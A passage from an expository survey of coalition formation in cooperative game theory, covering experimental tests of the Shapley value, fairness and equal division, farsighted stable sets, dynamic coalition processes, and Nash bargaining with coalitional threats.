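| Equal division | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Offers in turn | 23.4 | 25.5 | 25.0 | 26.1 |
| Demands in turn | 23.1 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 26.7 |

Chessa and colleagues conclude that demands implement the Shapley value better, because the average payoffs do not differ significantly from it in games 1, 3 and 4. This is weak evidence in game 1, where player 4's average is closer to 25 than to 30.4. Player 4's payoff ranged from 12 to 48 over only 23 rounds, so the test could hardly detect the gap.

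The players also did not behave as the theory predicts. In equilibrium, the first mover takes the full amount they add by joining the other three, so player 4 would take 50 when moving first in game 1. Payoffs equal the Shapley value only when averaged over who moves first. First movers who made offers claimed between 35% and 67% of this added amount in games 1, 3 and 4, while those who made demands claimed none of it on average. So even where average payoffs under demands resemble the Shapley value, the equilibrium argument does not explain the resemblance.

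In David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein's procedure, players first bid for the right to propose, and in equilibrium everyone gets exactly their Shapley value in every round. In *The effect of choosing a proposer through a bidding procedure*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022) found that this procedure performed worse than having players make offers in turn, probably because the subjects had trouble understanding it.

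### Bargaining with fewer rules

The same team then removed most of the rules. In *An experimental Nash program* (2023, last revised July 2025), 344 other students played the same four games, but anyone could make or revise offers or demands at any time during a period of five to six minutes. Some groups could also chat, with every message visible to the whole group.

Game 3 is the most informative of the four games because its Shapley value is far from equal division. Equal division is also outside the game's core, since it gives players 2, 3 and 4 a total of 150, and they can earn 160 without player 1. The payoffs below are averages over the rounds in which all four players formed a single coalition.

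| | All four | {2,3,4}, {1} | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | | | 22.1 | 52.1 | 54.6 | 71.3 |
| Equal division | | | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Demands in turn | 13% | 56% | 21.0 | 52.7 | 57.3 | 68.0 |
| Offers in turn | 48% | 13% | 45.5 | 48.7 | 50.5 | 55.3 |
| Free demands | 48% | 23% | 36.5 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 59.8 |
| Free demands with chat | 62% | 19% | 42.5 | 50.8 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
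| Free offers | 52% | 32% | 33.7 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 59.3 |
| Free offers with chat | 74% | 21% | 39.7 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 57.3 |

When players in this experiment made demands in turn, the results were very close to the Shapley value, but only in the 6 of 48 rounds in which a grand coalition formed. Groups that reach agreement under such a difficult procedure may not be typical.

Over all four games, the grand coalition formed in 69% to 79% of rounds under the free procedures, compared with 62% and 40% when players took turns. The free procedures did better because players could revise failed offers. In game 1, 27% of first offers in the free procedure without chat led to a grand coalition, against 63% under the turn-taking rules, but after revisions 77% of the free rounds ended in one. Free offers did not significantly outperform offers in turn in games 2 and 4. The team ran the sessions at different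 times between 2019 and 2022, so differences between the groups of students may account for part of the gap.

Whether players made offers or demands mattered a great deal when they took turns, but did not significantly affect how often the grand coalition formed when they could act freely. Under all six procedures, some groups failed to cooperate fully, and player 4, the strongest, averaged significantly less than the Shapley value in every game.

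Baron, Bowen and Nunnari found that coalitions formed more often and lasted longer when people could communicate, whether publicly or privately, than when they could not. Private communication led to more majority coalitions and fewer that included everyone.

### Equal division and other ideas of fairness

Equal division explains many of these results. In game 1, players who could chat divided the 100 exactly equally in 64 of the 73 grand coalitions they formed, compared with 34 of 72 without chat. The equal division lies in the core, so we cannot use game 1 to determine whether players cared about blocking or only about equality.

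In Game 3 with free demands and chat, 18 of the 26 grand coalitions divided the 200 equally, although players 2, 3 and 4 could all have done better without player 1. Few of the chats mentioned this possibility. When players 2, 3 and 4 did leave together under the free procedures, at least one of them usually got more than 50, so some people did see the opportunity. *Humans and the core partition* (Collins and Etemadidavan, 2022) also found that the core predicted coalitions poorly. In 62 trials of two glove games, people ended up in a coalition that belongs to a core-stable partition only about 42% of the time.

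Equal sharing also had limits. In game 2, where player 1 contributes nothing, players making free offers formed {2,3,4} in 47 of 86 rounds and the grand coalition, which includes player 1, in only 12. The three players most often divided their payoff (30, 30, 40), close to the Shapley value of (28.3, 30.8, 40.8). When players made offers in turn, player 1 joined the grand coalition in 18 of 40 rounds and got 18 on average. Under that procedure, a proposer could not leave player 1 out and had to drop out if the offer was refused. Much of the apparent generosity towards player 1 was therefore probably an attempt to avoid a veto.

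People also favour a compromise between equal division and the Shapley value when they have nothing to gain. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2019) asked impartial observers to allocate money among people whose groups could earn different amounts. A one-parameter weighted average of the two solutions described their choices well. This suggests that people divide equally partly because they think it is fair, and not only because it is a convenient way to end a negotiation.

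Another view of fairness is that shares should reflect what each player contributes. *Now that I see it your way, I choose you* describes a game that psychologists often use to study this. Three players have 4, 3 and 2 votes, and any coalition with at least 5 votes wins a prize. Any two players can win together, so the differences in votes don't matter strategically, and the Shapley value gives each player a third of the prize. But if coalitions divide the prize in proportion to votes, the player with 2 votes gets one third by joining the strongest player and two fifths by joining the middle one. The two weaker players therefore prefer to form a coalition with each other.

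In *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021) confirmed in a laboratory and on two online platforms that coalitions often exclude the player with the most resources. Strong players claimed larger shares, and weak players expected this, so they approached each other from the start. A solution based only on the characteristic function cannot explain why players with equal bargaining positions fare differently.

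### Groups whose decisions affect outsiders

All the games so far have fixed worths, whereas experiments with externalities mostly use public goods. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010), Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm let players choose whether to join a coalition under different rules. When members had to contribute the amount that was best for the whole coalition, few people joined, as theory predicts.

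Asking members to contribute less did not bring in more of them, even though it should make joining more attractive. Letting each member suggest a minimum contribution, with the lowest suggestion binding on everyone in the coalition, did help. Members then knew that they would never have to contribute more than they had suggested. As with free bargaining, how members reached the terms mattered as well as the terms themselves.

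Coalitions can also achieve more than theory predicts. *The Corona-Pandemic* discusses an experiment by Alejandro Caparrós and colleagues on a weakest-link game, in which everyone's benefit depends on the lowest contribution, as when one country's poor disease control endangers all the others. Players who volunteered could form a team if they all confirmed, and the team then adopted the lowest contribution any member proposed. Theory predicts that such a team makes no difference when players are identical, but in the experiment it could change the outcome substantially. The unanimity rules may explain this by making it safer to propose a high contribution.

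Letting people choose their group can also separate those with different motives. Upadhyay (2025) studied players who differed in how much they cared about whoever was worst off, and who did not know how much the others cared. When they could form coalitions before contributing, they sorted themselves by preference and contributed more.

These experiments test whether people join a coalition, but not the richer predictions of partition-function theory, such as which of several rival coalitions will form. Chessa and colleagues say future experiments should cover partition function games, among others.

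### Small groups, small stakes and enforced agreements

The detailed results above come from groups of three or four, but several striking predictions need more players. In the six-firm market, for example, the theory predicts that one firm will stay out while the other five form a cartel, and we can't tell from four-player experiments whether people would reason that far ahead. Larger groups would also find it harder to agree on a division, so the high rates of full cooperation under free bargaining may not carry over.

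The stakes were also low. In the Osaka experiments, a point was worth 20 yen, and only two of the eight rounds counted for payment. By accepting equal division instead of the Shapley value, player 4 in game 1 would lose about 108 yen, or roughly a dollar, and only if that round counted. Online studies pay similar amounts. In *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation*, 726 people negotiated in groups of three for total payments of £2.50 to £5. People lose little money by accepting equal division at these stakes, and they might bargain harder over larger sums.

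In most of these experiments the computer also enforced every agreement, as cooperative theory assumes. *Too Big to Prevail* examines what happens when the members of a coalition can renegotiate the division after it has formed. Being too strong can then hurt a player, because the others have little reason to trust a promise to share from someone who will be able to demand more later. The experiment confirmed this prediction. Strong players may therefore be left out of the winning coalition even if nobody cares about fairness.

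## Foresight, and a dynamic process that contains both blocking and bargaining

In *Too Big to Prevail*, strong players lost partners because the others anticipated the renegotiation that would follow the first agreement. Most of the solutions described so far allow no such foresight, or allow it only by assuming that a coalition that has split can never merge again. Theories of farsighted players drop that assumption and let any coalition change the situation if it has the power to do so. Players judge a move by the final outcome after all the moves that follow it.

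### States, and who can change them

The general setting consists of a set of states, a payoff for every player in every state, and an effectivity relation, which lists the coalitions that can change x into y for any two states x and y. In a game with coalitions, a state is usually a partition together with a list of payoffs. A simple example, adapted from one by Licun Xue, has two players and three states.

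| State | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | Player 1, to b |
| b | 0 | 0 | Player 2, to c |
| c | 2 | 2 | Nobody |

If player 1 looks only one step ahead, state a is stable, because player 1 gets less in b. The core therefore contains both a and c. But player 2 would certainly move from b to c. If player 1 foresees this, player 1 will leave a and accept a payoff of 0 in b for a while to get 2 in c.

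Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set is the oldest solution that looks beyond the first objection. As before, no objection may lead from one state in the set to another, and every state outside the set must face an objection that leads into it. An objection therefore counts only if it leads to a stable state. In the example the stable set is {a, c}, the same as the core, so it does not help here. John Harsanyi countered in 1974 that a coalition may move to an unstable state precisely because others will then move on from it. Player 1 leaves a for this reason.

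Harsanyi's remedy was to replace blocking with a longer-sighted relation. In its current form, state y farsightedly dominates state x if a chain of moves leads from x = y₀ through y₁, y₂ and so on to yₘ = y, and

uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(yₖ₋₁) for every member i of the coalition that makes move k, at every step k.

Each coalition compares the final state with the one in which it acts, and ignores the states in between. A farsighted stable set meets the same two conditions as before, with farsighted domination in place of blocking. In the example, it contains only c.

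Foresight also gives a stable outcome in the three-firm cartel with equal sharing, where no partition was stable if firms ignored reactions. Suppose that any group may form and that those it leaves behind stay together. A firm that leaves the full cartel to earn a profit of 16 cannot expect to keep that profit, because the other two will separate and all three will then merge again. The only farsighted stable set consists of the full cartel alone.

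### What a coalition can impose on outsiders

Harsanyi kept the original stable set's rule that a coalition can move to any list of payoffs for all the players, as long as it can achieve its own members' payoffs. Ray and Vohra (2015), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, point out that this gives the coalition complete power over what outsiders get. This makes little difference to myopic players, who don't care what outsiders get, but it is a problem when coalitions are farsighted, because they can use outsiders' payoffs to steer the moves that follow.

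An example in Ray and Vohra's survey shows how far this can go. Any pair from players 1, 2 and 3 earns 2, and all three earn 6. Player 4 adds nothing to any coalition. Under Harsanyi's rule, the payoffs (1, 1, 0, 4) form a farsighted stable set by themselves, and they dominate the equal division (2, 2, 2, 0) as follows:

1. Player 4 moves to (6, 0, 0, 0), hoping to end with 4.
2. Player 2, who now has 0, moves to (0, 0, 0, 6).
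3. Players 1 and 2, who both have 0, move to (1, 1, 0, 4).

The first step works only because player 4, who has nothing to offer anyone, can take the payoffs of players 2 and 3 and hand them to player 1.

Ray and Vohra fix this problem by restricting effectivity with a condition they call coalitional sovereignty. A coalition that forms may reorganise itself and divide what it can earn in any way, but coalitions that lose no members keep their membership and, in games without externalities, their payoffs.

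For characteristic functions, the repaired solution is closely related to the core. Any division of v(N) that gives every smaller coalition strictly more than its worth forms a farsighted stable set by itself. The three municipalities, for example, save 20 together, East saves 10 with either of the others, and West and South save nothing as a pair. Both (10, 5, 5) and (18, 1, 1) meet the condition. If (10, 5, 5) is the accepted division and someone proposes (18, 1, 1), West and South can walk out. Everyone then has 0, and all three gain by returning to (10, 5, 5). If (18, 1, 1) is the accepted division instead, East can walk out of a proposed (10, 5, 5) in the same way. Each division is stable if the municipalities expect it, so foresight alone does not narrow down how they share the 20.

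The exact condition for a division to be stable by itself is slightly weaker, and *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* (Vohra and Ray, 2018) gives it. The division must be efficient. Also, whenever one or more non-overlapping coalitions could each earn their members' payoffs on their own, and together they leave out at least one player, some coalition of the left-out players must be able to do the same. Every division that meets this condition lies in the coalition structure core, but some divisions in that core do not meet it.

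In the glove game, the result is further from the core, which gives everything to player 1, the owner of the only left glove. Each farsighted stable set instead gives player 1 a fixed amount strictly between 0 and 1, and players 2 and 3 may divide the rest in any way. They can obtain a share because they can jointly refuse to trade. Refusing earns them nothing immediately, so it does not affect the core, but it also leaves player 1 with nothing, and all three then gain from a new agreement. In majority voting among three players, where the core is empty, the three outcomes in which a pair splits the prize equally form a farsighted stable set.

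Farsighted stable sets need not exist. In 1968, William Lucas found a characteristic function game without a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set. Later authors proved that Harsanyi's farsighted version generally exists in such games, but their proofs let coalitions dictate outsiders' payoffs. *Rational expectations and farsighted stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2017) shows that a three-player game with a cycle of preferences, in which each player prefers a different partner, has neither a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set nor a farsighted one.

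Fewer results are available for games with externalities. *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (Chander, 2015) gives conditions under which a single division x of the grand coalition's worth is stable. Every player must get at least as much under x as when all are separate. In any partition between full cooperation and complete separation, at least one coalition of two or more players must earn no more than its members get under x. Someone in that coalition then has a reason to leave. The players can leave one at a time until they are all separate, and then agree on x together.

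Equal division of the full cartel's profit meets these conditions for any number of identical firms. By contrast, the recursive core is empty for six firms, and equilibrium binding agreements rule out a full cartel of five to eight firms. The results differ because here abandoned firms can break up temporarily to bring everyone back. Chander also interprets the union of all farsighted stable sets as a core. With positive externalities, this union lies between the core under the stay-together rule and the core under the singletons rule. The glove game is a counterexample to the draft's further claim that farsighted stable sets for characteristic functions always contain a single payoff list.

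### Hoping for the best and fearing the worst

Farsighted domination requires only that some chain of moves would reward the players who take part, and they may not be able to count on that chain. Michael Chwe's largest consistent set, from 1994, makes the opposite assumption. A coalition refrains from moving if any stable state that could follow would leave even one of its members no better off. Formally, a set K is consistent if it contains exactly the states x that pass the following test. For every coalition S that can move from x to some state y, there is a state z in K such that

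- z is y itself or farsightedly dominates y, and
- some member of S gets no more at z than at x.

The largest consistent set is the consistent set that contains all the others.

Ray and Vohra compare the two solutions by giving player 2 a choice at b between c and a fourth state, d. Nobody can leave c or d. The table uses smaller payoffs than theirs.

| Payoffs at c | Payoffs at d | What player 2 would choose | Farsighted stable set | Largest consistent set |
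|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (0, 3) | d | {c, d} | {a, c, d} |
| (2, 3) | (0, 2) | c | {c, d} | {a, c, d} |

In the first row, player 1 should stay at a, because leaving leads to d and a payoff of 0. The farsighted stable set wrongly excludes a, because it lets player 1 hope for c. In the second row, player 1 should leave, but the largest consistent set includes a, because it lets player 1 fear a choice that player 2 has no reason to make. Neither solution changes when player 2's preferences change.

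If players are pessimistic about what might follow a deviation, almost every outcome can be stable. In the cycle of three players, players 2 and 3 would like to break up the pair {1,2} and form {2,3}. But player 3 might then leave for player 1, leaving player 2 alone, and this risk deters player 2. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so the largest consistent set contains all three. The set is therefore useful mainly for identifying outcomes that cannot be stable.

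### Agreeing on what will happen next

Dutta and Vohra trace these errors to two omissions. Neither solution requires a coalition to choose its best available move, and both allow different players to expect different continuations from the same state. Their remedy is an expectation that all players share. It specifies, for each state, which coalition will move and where to, or that nobody will move. It must meet three conditions:

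1. If nobody is expected to move from a state, no coalition can gain for all its members by moving, given what everyone expects to follow.
2. If a move is expected, every coalition that acts in the resulting chain gains by the time it ends.
3. The coalition that moves has no other move that would end better for all its members.

The states from which nobody moves form a rational expectations farsighted stable set. In the four-state example, the third condition makes player 2 choose d in the first row and c in the second, so player 1 stays in one case and leaves in the other.

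Shared expectations also change the prediction for the glove game. Under the farsighted stable set that gives player 1 half, players 2 and 3 upset (0.6, 0.4, 0) by walking out, and player 2 expects to get more than 0.4 afterwards. They also upset (0.6, 0, 0.4) by walking out, but there player 3 expects more than 0.4. Both walkouts lead to the same breakdown, after which players 2 and 3 will have only 0.5 to share, so the two expectations cannot both be right.

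Dutta and Vohra find a small set of outcomes that avoids the contradiction. One version contains only (½, ¼, ¼), (¾, ¼, 0) and (¾, 0, ¼), and every player expects a breakdown to lead to (½, ¼, ¼). At (¾, ¼, 0), player 3 would gain from a breakdown, but player 2 gets ¼ either way and has no reason to help cause one.

Vohra and Ray instead let expectations depend on history. What follows a breakdown may then depend on which agreement broke down, so the two expectations about the glove game are compatible. They also impose a stricter optimality requirement, that no coalition can do better by intervening at any point, even when another coalition is due to move. Their main theorem gives two properties that allow a farsighted stable set to meet this requirement.

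One property ensures that the players can punish an intervention. If player j gets more in one stable state than in another, a third stable state must hold j to the lower payoff while giving everyone else at least as much as they get in the first. The other property requires that no coalition can use its own worth to give its members the higher payoffs they get in another stable state. Sets with a single payoff list and the glove game's sets that give player 1 a fixed amount have both properties, so a large family of outcomes that Dutta and Vohra reject survives. The right repair depends on whether negotiators treat all breakdowns alike or remember what led to each one.

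The proof contained an error. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (Newton, 2020) gave a counterexample to a lemma in the proof and an extra condition under which the lemma holds. The condition is that when some members of a coalition leave to join a move, what happens to those left behind does not depend on how outsiders are grouped or paid. This condition is in the spirit of coalitional sovereignty, so the correction limits the theorem without undermining its purpose.

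Letting expectations depend on history also helps ensure that a solution exists. The three-player cycle has no rational expectations farsighted stable set, but *Coalition formation and history dependence* (Dutta and Vartiainen, 2020) shows that solutions with history-dependent expectations exist in all finite games and in all partition function games with transferable utility.

### A process that unfolds over time

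Ray and Vohra's survey replaces abstract chains with a process in which moves take time and players receive payoffs along the way. It continues indefinitely over dates 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each date:

1. A protocol names an active coalition, possibly at random, and the outsiders it may invite as partners.
2. The active coalition either leaves the state unchanged or proposes a new one. The coalition and the partners it invites must together be effective for the move.
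3. The partners reply in turn. If one refuses, the state does not change, and the history records who refused.
4. All players receive that date's payoffs in the resulting state.

A player's value at date t, given the history so far, is the expected discounted sum of current and future payoffs:

Vᵢ = E[uᵢ(xₜ) + δuᵢ(xₜ₊₁) + δ²uᵢ(xₜ₊₂) + …],

where xₜ is the state at date t and the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1.

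A move is profitable if no member of the active coalition would prefer to leave the state unchanged and no invited partner would prefer to refuse. It is efficient if the active coalition has no other profitable move that all its members strictly prefer. "Efficient" here concerns only the active coalition, not the players as a whole. In an equilibrium process of coalition formation, every active coalition makes a profitable and efficient move after every possible history.

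In the original three-state example, suppose that each player can act as soon as they have a move. Staying at a gives player 1 a payoff of 1 at every date, worth 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Leaving gives 0 at once and 2 at every later date, worth 2δ/(1 − δ). Player 1 therefore leaves if δ > ½ and stays if δ < ½. The discount factor measures how much the future matters, so myopia and foresight are no longer separate assumptions. In the versions with a fourth state, efficiency requires player 2 to choose the better of c and d.

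The protocol matters when two players both want to make the next move. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, players 2 and 3 can jointly choose a state that gives them 5 each, or a state from which either of them can make the final move. Whoever makes that move gets 20 and the other gets 10. Xue tried to avoid optimism and pessimism by testing whole paths for stability. Here, no path from the second state is stable, because each player would rather make the final move, so Xue's test cannot rule out the choice that gives them only 5 each. If a protocol selects the final mover by a fair coin toss, both players expect 15 and choose the second state.

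### Blocking and bargaining as special cases

If active coalitions never have partners, every move is an act of blocking by one coalition alone. Suppose there are no externalities, merging never reduces what coalitions can achieve, coalitions can split but not merge, and any subgroup may leave. Under mild technical assumptions, the states at which every equilibrium process can come to rest are exactly those in which each coalition's division lies in the core of the game among its own members. For identical players with positive externalities and transferable utility, the resting states are equilibrium binding agreements if players are patient and there are no ties.

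The blocking case also covers situations in which only some groups can act. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, a group with more than half of a ruling coalition's power can expel the rest, and those who remain share a payoff of 1 in proportion to their power. Suppose three players have power 4, 5 and 6. Players 1 and 2 could expel player 3, which would raise player 1's payoff from 4/15 to 4/9. But player 2 would then hold five of the remaining nine units and would expel player 1 next. Player 1 would get 4/9 once and then nothing, so player 1 refuses if δ > 2/5. In each of the other pairs, the weaker player refuses for the same reason, even though both players would gain at first by expelling the third.

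If the active coalition is always a single player who may invite partners, the process becomes bargaining by offers. Ray and Vohra prove that an equilibrium of a bargaining game is an equilibrium process if players accept every proposal immediately and, when indifferent, do what the proposer prefers. The protocol can either let a refuser propose next or choose proposers at random, so it covers both rules discussed earlier. At the time of the survey, nobody had explored the intermediate case, in which an active group of several players recruits further partners.

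The model thus unites two theories of how coalitions form, but it doesn't fully unite non-cooperative and cooperative games, because it takes what coalitions can earn as given, as most bargaining procedures do. It also assumes that coalitions carry out whatever they agree to. Ray and Vohra separate the formation of a cartel from its enforcement and study only formation, so the model can't represent a firm that signs the agreement and secretly produces more.

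They do not prove that an equilibrium process always exists. Vartiainen (2011), in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium*, studied an earlier model by Hideo Konishi and Debraj Ray, which has no protocol, and proved that if moves may depend on history, there is a process that eventually settles down. Its resting states always belong to Chwe's largest consistent set.

### Efficiency when agreements can expire

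Effectivity can also represent how long agreements last. If agreements are permanent, nobody who has joined a coalition can move again. Outcomes are then often inefficient, as in the bargaining models described earlier.

Agreements that last for only one date give free-riders less security. In the public-goods example, full cooperation pays 12 each, a lone free-rider gets 16 while the other two get 7 each, and complete separation pays 6 each. Suppose that after a player leaves, one of the other two leaves as well, and all three then return to full cooperation. The first leaver gets 16 and then 6 instead of 12 twice. Leaving is unprofitable if

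12 + 12δ > 16 + 6δ, or δ > 2/3.

In Ray and Vohra's analysis, the process can then stop only at full cooperation, provided three separate players get the chance to reunite before any pair can form.

If the free-rider gets 19 instead of 16, leaving gains 7 at once and loses at most 6 later, so a player will leave however patient the players are. The process then cycles forever from full cooperation to one free-rider to complete separation. Each player averages (12 + 11 + 6)/3, or about 9.67, where 11 is the average payoff in the free-rider stage because the three take turns as free-rider. Full cooperation is still stable under the static theory of farsighted stable sets, because that theory leaves out what players earn along the way.

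### Efficiency when agreements can be renegotiated

An agreement may instead remain in force until everyone who signed it agrees to a change. In games without externalities, this rule largely removes the inefficiency. In Maschler's game, the pair at lunch left player 3 out for fear of losing control of the negotiation. If they can sign first and renegotiate later, their agreement protects them, so they form a pair, then admit player 3 and share with him only the extra 1 that all three can earn. If the player who refuses an offer proposes next and players are patient, all three end up in one coalition.

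Kyle Hyndman and Ray proved a general version in 2007. Without externalities, every equilibrium eventually settles down. It settles at an efficient state if there are finitely many states and players who do not randomise are "benign", meaning that they prefer others to do better when nobody is made worse off. Suppose the players are stuck at an inefficient state. One of them can propose an improvement at no risk, because existing agreements protect everyone if the proposal fails. A player would refuse only if refusing led to something better still, so a benign proposer always wants to try.

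Without benign players, negotiations can stall. Suppose four players earn 3 together, {1,2} and {3,4} earn 1 each, and all other coalitions earn nothing. The two pairs may form and go no further, because anyone who refused a proposal for full cooperation would then demand the entire gain. A proposer who expects this has nothing to gain from making an offer, so the players stay at a total of 2.

Externalities cause a more serious problem, because a player who releases others from an agreement may be harmed by what those others do next. Ray and Vohra illustrate this with a failed partnership in which the three players cannot usefully work together.

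| Partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3} | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| {1,3}, {2} | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| {2,3}, {1} | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {1,2,3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that players 1 and 2 are partners. All three players would do better apart, but once player 2 is free, players 2 and 3 will form a pair and leave player 1 with nothing. Player 1 would get 6 for one date and lose 5 at every later date, and so refuses to separate if δ > 1/6. Players 2 and 3 could solve the problem by promising never to become partners, if the law allowed it. They could also pay player 1 in advance, because they gain 15 between them by pairing up and player 1 loses only 5.

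Such payments can also create inefficiency. Suppose three players do best when separate, but any two can form a partnership that gives them less and leaves the third with nothing. Without payments between coalitions, nobody forms one. Armando Gomes and Philippe Jehiel showed that if players can make large payments in advance and proposers are chosen at random, no stationary equilibrium settles at the efficient state. Players form bad partnerships so that the outsider will pay them to separate, and this happens again after each payment.

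Two conditions rule out permanent inefficiency in stationary equilibria of games with transferable utility. If players can pay one another in advance and there are finitely many states apart from these payments, the condition is that there is an efficient state from which no sequence of moves by others can hurt a player who takes no part. Without such payments, the condition is that the grand coalition can always give every player at least what they get in any other partition. Partition functions derived from strategic games always meet this second condition.

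The second condition changes the prediction for the six-firm market, where permanent agreements led to one outsider and a cartel of five. Those two coalitions together earn 32, and the full cartel earns 36, so renegotiation cannot end with those two coalitions. But the firms may pass through less profitable partitions first, and they do not recover the profits they lose in the meantime.

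## Bargaining inside coalitions and competition between them

*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) starts from the players' actions, whereas most models of how coalitions form take what each coalition can earn as given. The members of each coalition bargain over what they do and get, and the coalition competes with the others in a strategic game. The model determines both which coalitions form and the players' payoffs. The paper, which had not appeared in a journal by mid-2026, extends a bargaining solution that Nash proposed for two people in 1950.

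### Nash's solution for two people

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in several ways and who each get a known payoff, dᵢ, if they fail to agree. They can also settle on a lottery between agreements. Nash looked for a solution that meets four conditions:

1. No other agreement is better for both.
2. If the two people's positions are interchangeable, both get the same.
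3. Changing the zero point or the unit of either person's utility scale does not change which agreement they reach.
4. Ruling out agreements that they would not have chosen anyway does not change the result.

The only solution that meets all four is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains, (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂).

To see why, set both disagreement payoffs to zero and choose the units so that the largest product occurs at (1, 1). No available pair of payoffs then adds up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that usually gave (1, 1) and occasionally gave that pair would have expected payoffs with a product above 1. Now add imaginary agreements until the set is symmetric, without letting any total exceed 2. In this larger set, conditions 1 and 2 leave only (1, 1). By condition 4, (1, 1) is still the solution when the imaginary agreements are removed.

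In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them and have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Bill gives up the ball, although it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because he can compensate Jack only with goods. If they could use money, and the utilities were money values, Bill would keep the ball. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each would gain 9.

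*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) replaces the fourth condition with weaker ones. The resulting solutions may allow more outcomes, but they always include the outcomes that maximise some weighted version of Nash's product.

### Should we subtract what people could get elsewhere?

Suppose two players can share 10 and get nothing while they disagree, but player 1 could leave and earn 4 elsewhere. If we treat the 4 as a disagreement payoff, player 1 gets 4 plus half of the remaining 6, so the payoffs are (7, 3). If we only require that player 1 get at least 4, the equal split (5, 5) already meets that requirement, so the outside offer makes no difference. With an outside offer of 6, the payoffs would be (8, 2) by the first method and (6, 4) by the second.

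Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) defend the second method in *An Outside Option Experiment*, because a threat to leave for 4 is not credible when staying pays 5. They derived the method's prediction from a strategic model of bargaining, and it performed well in their experiment compared with subtracting the outside option.

It is unclear what subtraction would mean for coalitions, because a group that leaves can usually divide its earnings in many ways. Vohra and Ray therefore ask which treatment of threats to leave follows from general conditions like Nash's.

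### The coalitional Nash solution

In their model, every coalition smaller than the grand coalition has a set of threats, which are payoffs that its members could get by leaving. A threat blocks a proposed outcome if it would make all those members better off. The coalitional Nash solution considers only feasible outcomes that no threat blocks. Among these, it maximises

the product of (xᵢ − dᵢ)^γᵢ over all players i,

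where γᵢ is a positive number that represents player i's bargaining weight. The formula subtracts individual disagreement payoffs, but coalitions' threats only remove options. Improving a threat makes no difference until it would block an outcome that the players would otherwise choose.

Vohra and Ray prove that a solution has this form exactly when it meets five conditions, including these four. Utility scales do not matter, provided that we rescale the threats too. Removing unchosen outcomes while keeping the threats fixed does not change the choice. If only two outcomes are feasible, the players do not choose one that is worse for some of them and better for none. If a series of games approaches a limit and their solutions approach some outcome, that outcome is a solution of the limiting game. Adding a symmetry condition would make all the weights equal.

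The fifth condition, the expansion axiom, is new. With the disagreement payoffs set to zero, it applies when only two outcomes, x and y, are feasible and no threat blocks either. If x is a solution, perhaps tied with y, it must remain one after some enlargement of both outcomes that multiplies each player's payoffs by a factor greater than 1 and leaves the threats unchanged. The factor may differ between players.

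Since units do not matter, enlarging the payoffs while keeping the threats fixed is equivalent to shrinking the threats while keeping the payoffs fixed. So x remains a solution when the threats shrink a little. Vohra and Ray repeat this step and take limits until the threats have no effect. An outcome that beats or ties with another when threats are present must therefore also do so without them, when outcomes are ranked by their Nash products, so threats can affect the solution only by blocking outcomes.

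The axiom excludes, for example, a rule that subtracts 1 from the payoffs of players 1 and 2 as an allowance for their threats. Suppose these players can threaten to take (6, 0) or (0, 6), and the feasible outcomes are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4). The products of the adjusted payoffs are 2 · 2 · 1 = 4 and 1 · 1 · 4 = 4, so the outcomes tie. If we double the payoffs but not the threats, the products become 5 · 5 · 2 = 50 and 3 · 3 · 8 = 72, and (3, 3, 1) drops out. Every other enlargement has the same effect, which violates the axiom.

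Vohra and Ray consider the axiom natural and weak, but the theorem depends heavily on it. Anyone who thinks players should gain from a strong threat even when they would not carry it out has a reason to reject the axiom.

The theorem leaves open whether a player's disagreement payoff is the same as what that player could get by leaving alone. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra 2024), an earlier version without competing coalitions, defines the disagreement payoff as what a player gets when no coalition has formed. If the two payoffs are the same, the condition on utility scales requires subtracting that payoff. In their applications, Vohra and Ray set the payoff from inaction to zero, so what a player could earn alone is only a constraint.

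### Threats that a coalition would carry out

If every coalition can threaten any division of its worth, the outcomes that no coalition can block form the core. With equal weights, the solution is the core division with the largest product of payoffs. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, derived this division from a bargaining game in which proposers are chosen at random and only one coalition can form. If the game has an efficient stationary equilibrium, the payoffs approach this division as the players become more patient. Such an equilibrium may not exist, even when the core is non-empty.

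Vohra and Ray allow fewer threats. A coalition that leaves must divide its worth by the same bargaining solution, subject to threats from groups within it. We can therefore work out the threats of small coalitions first and use them to find the threats of larger ones.

Suppose each of three players earns nothing alone, any two earn 0.8 together, and all three earn 1. The core is empty, as in Maschler's game. But with equal weights a pair would split its 0.8 equally, so its only threat is (0.4, 0.4). This threat blocks a division of the 1 only if both members get less than 0.4, so at least two players must get 0.4 or more. The solution consists of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and its permutations.

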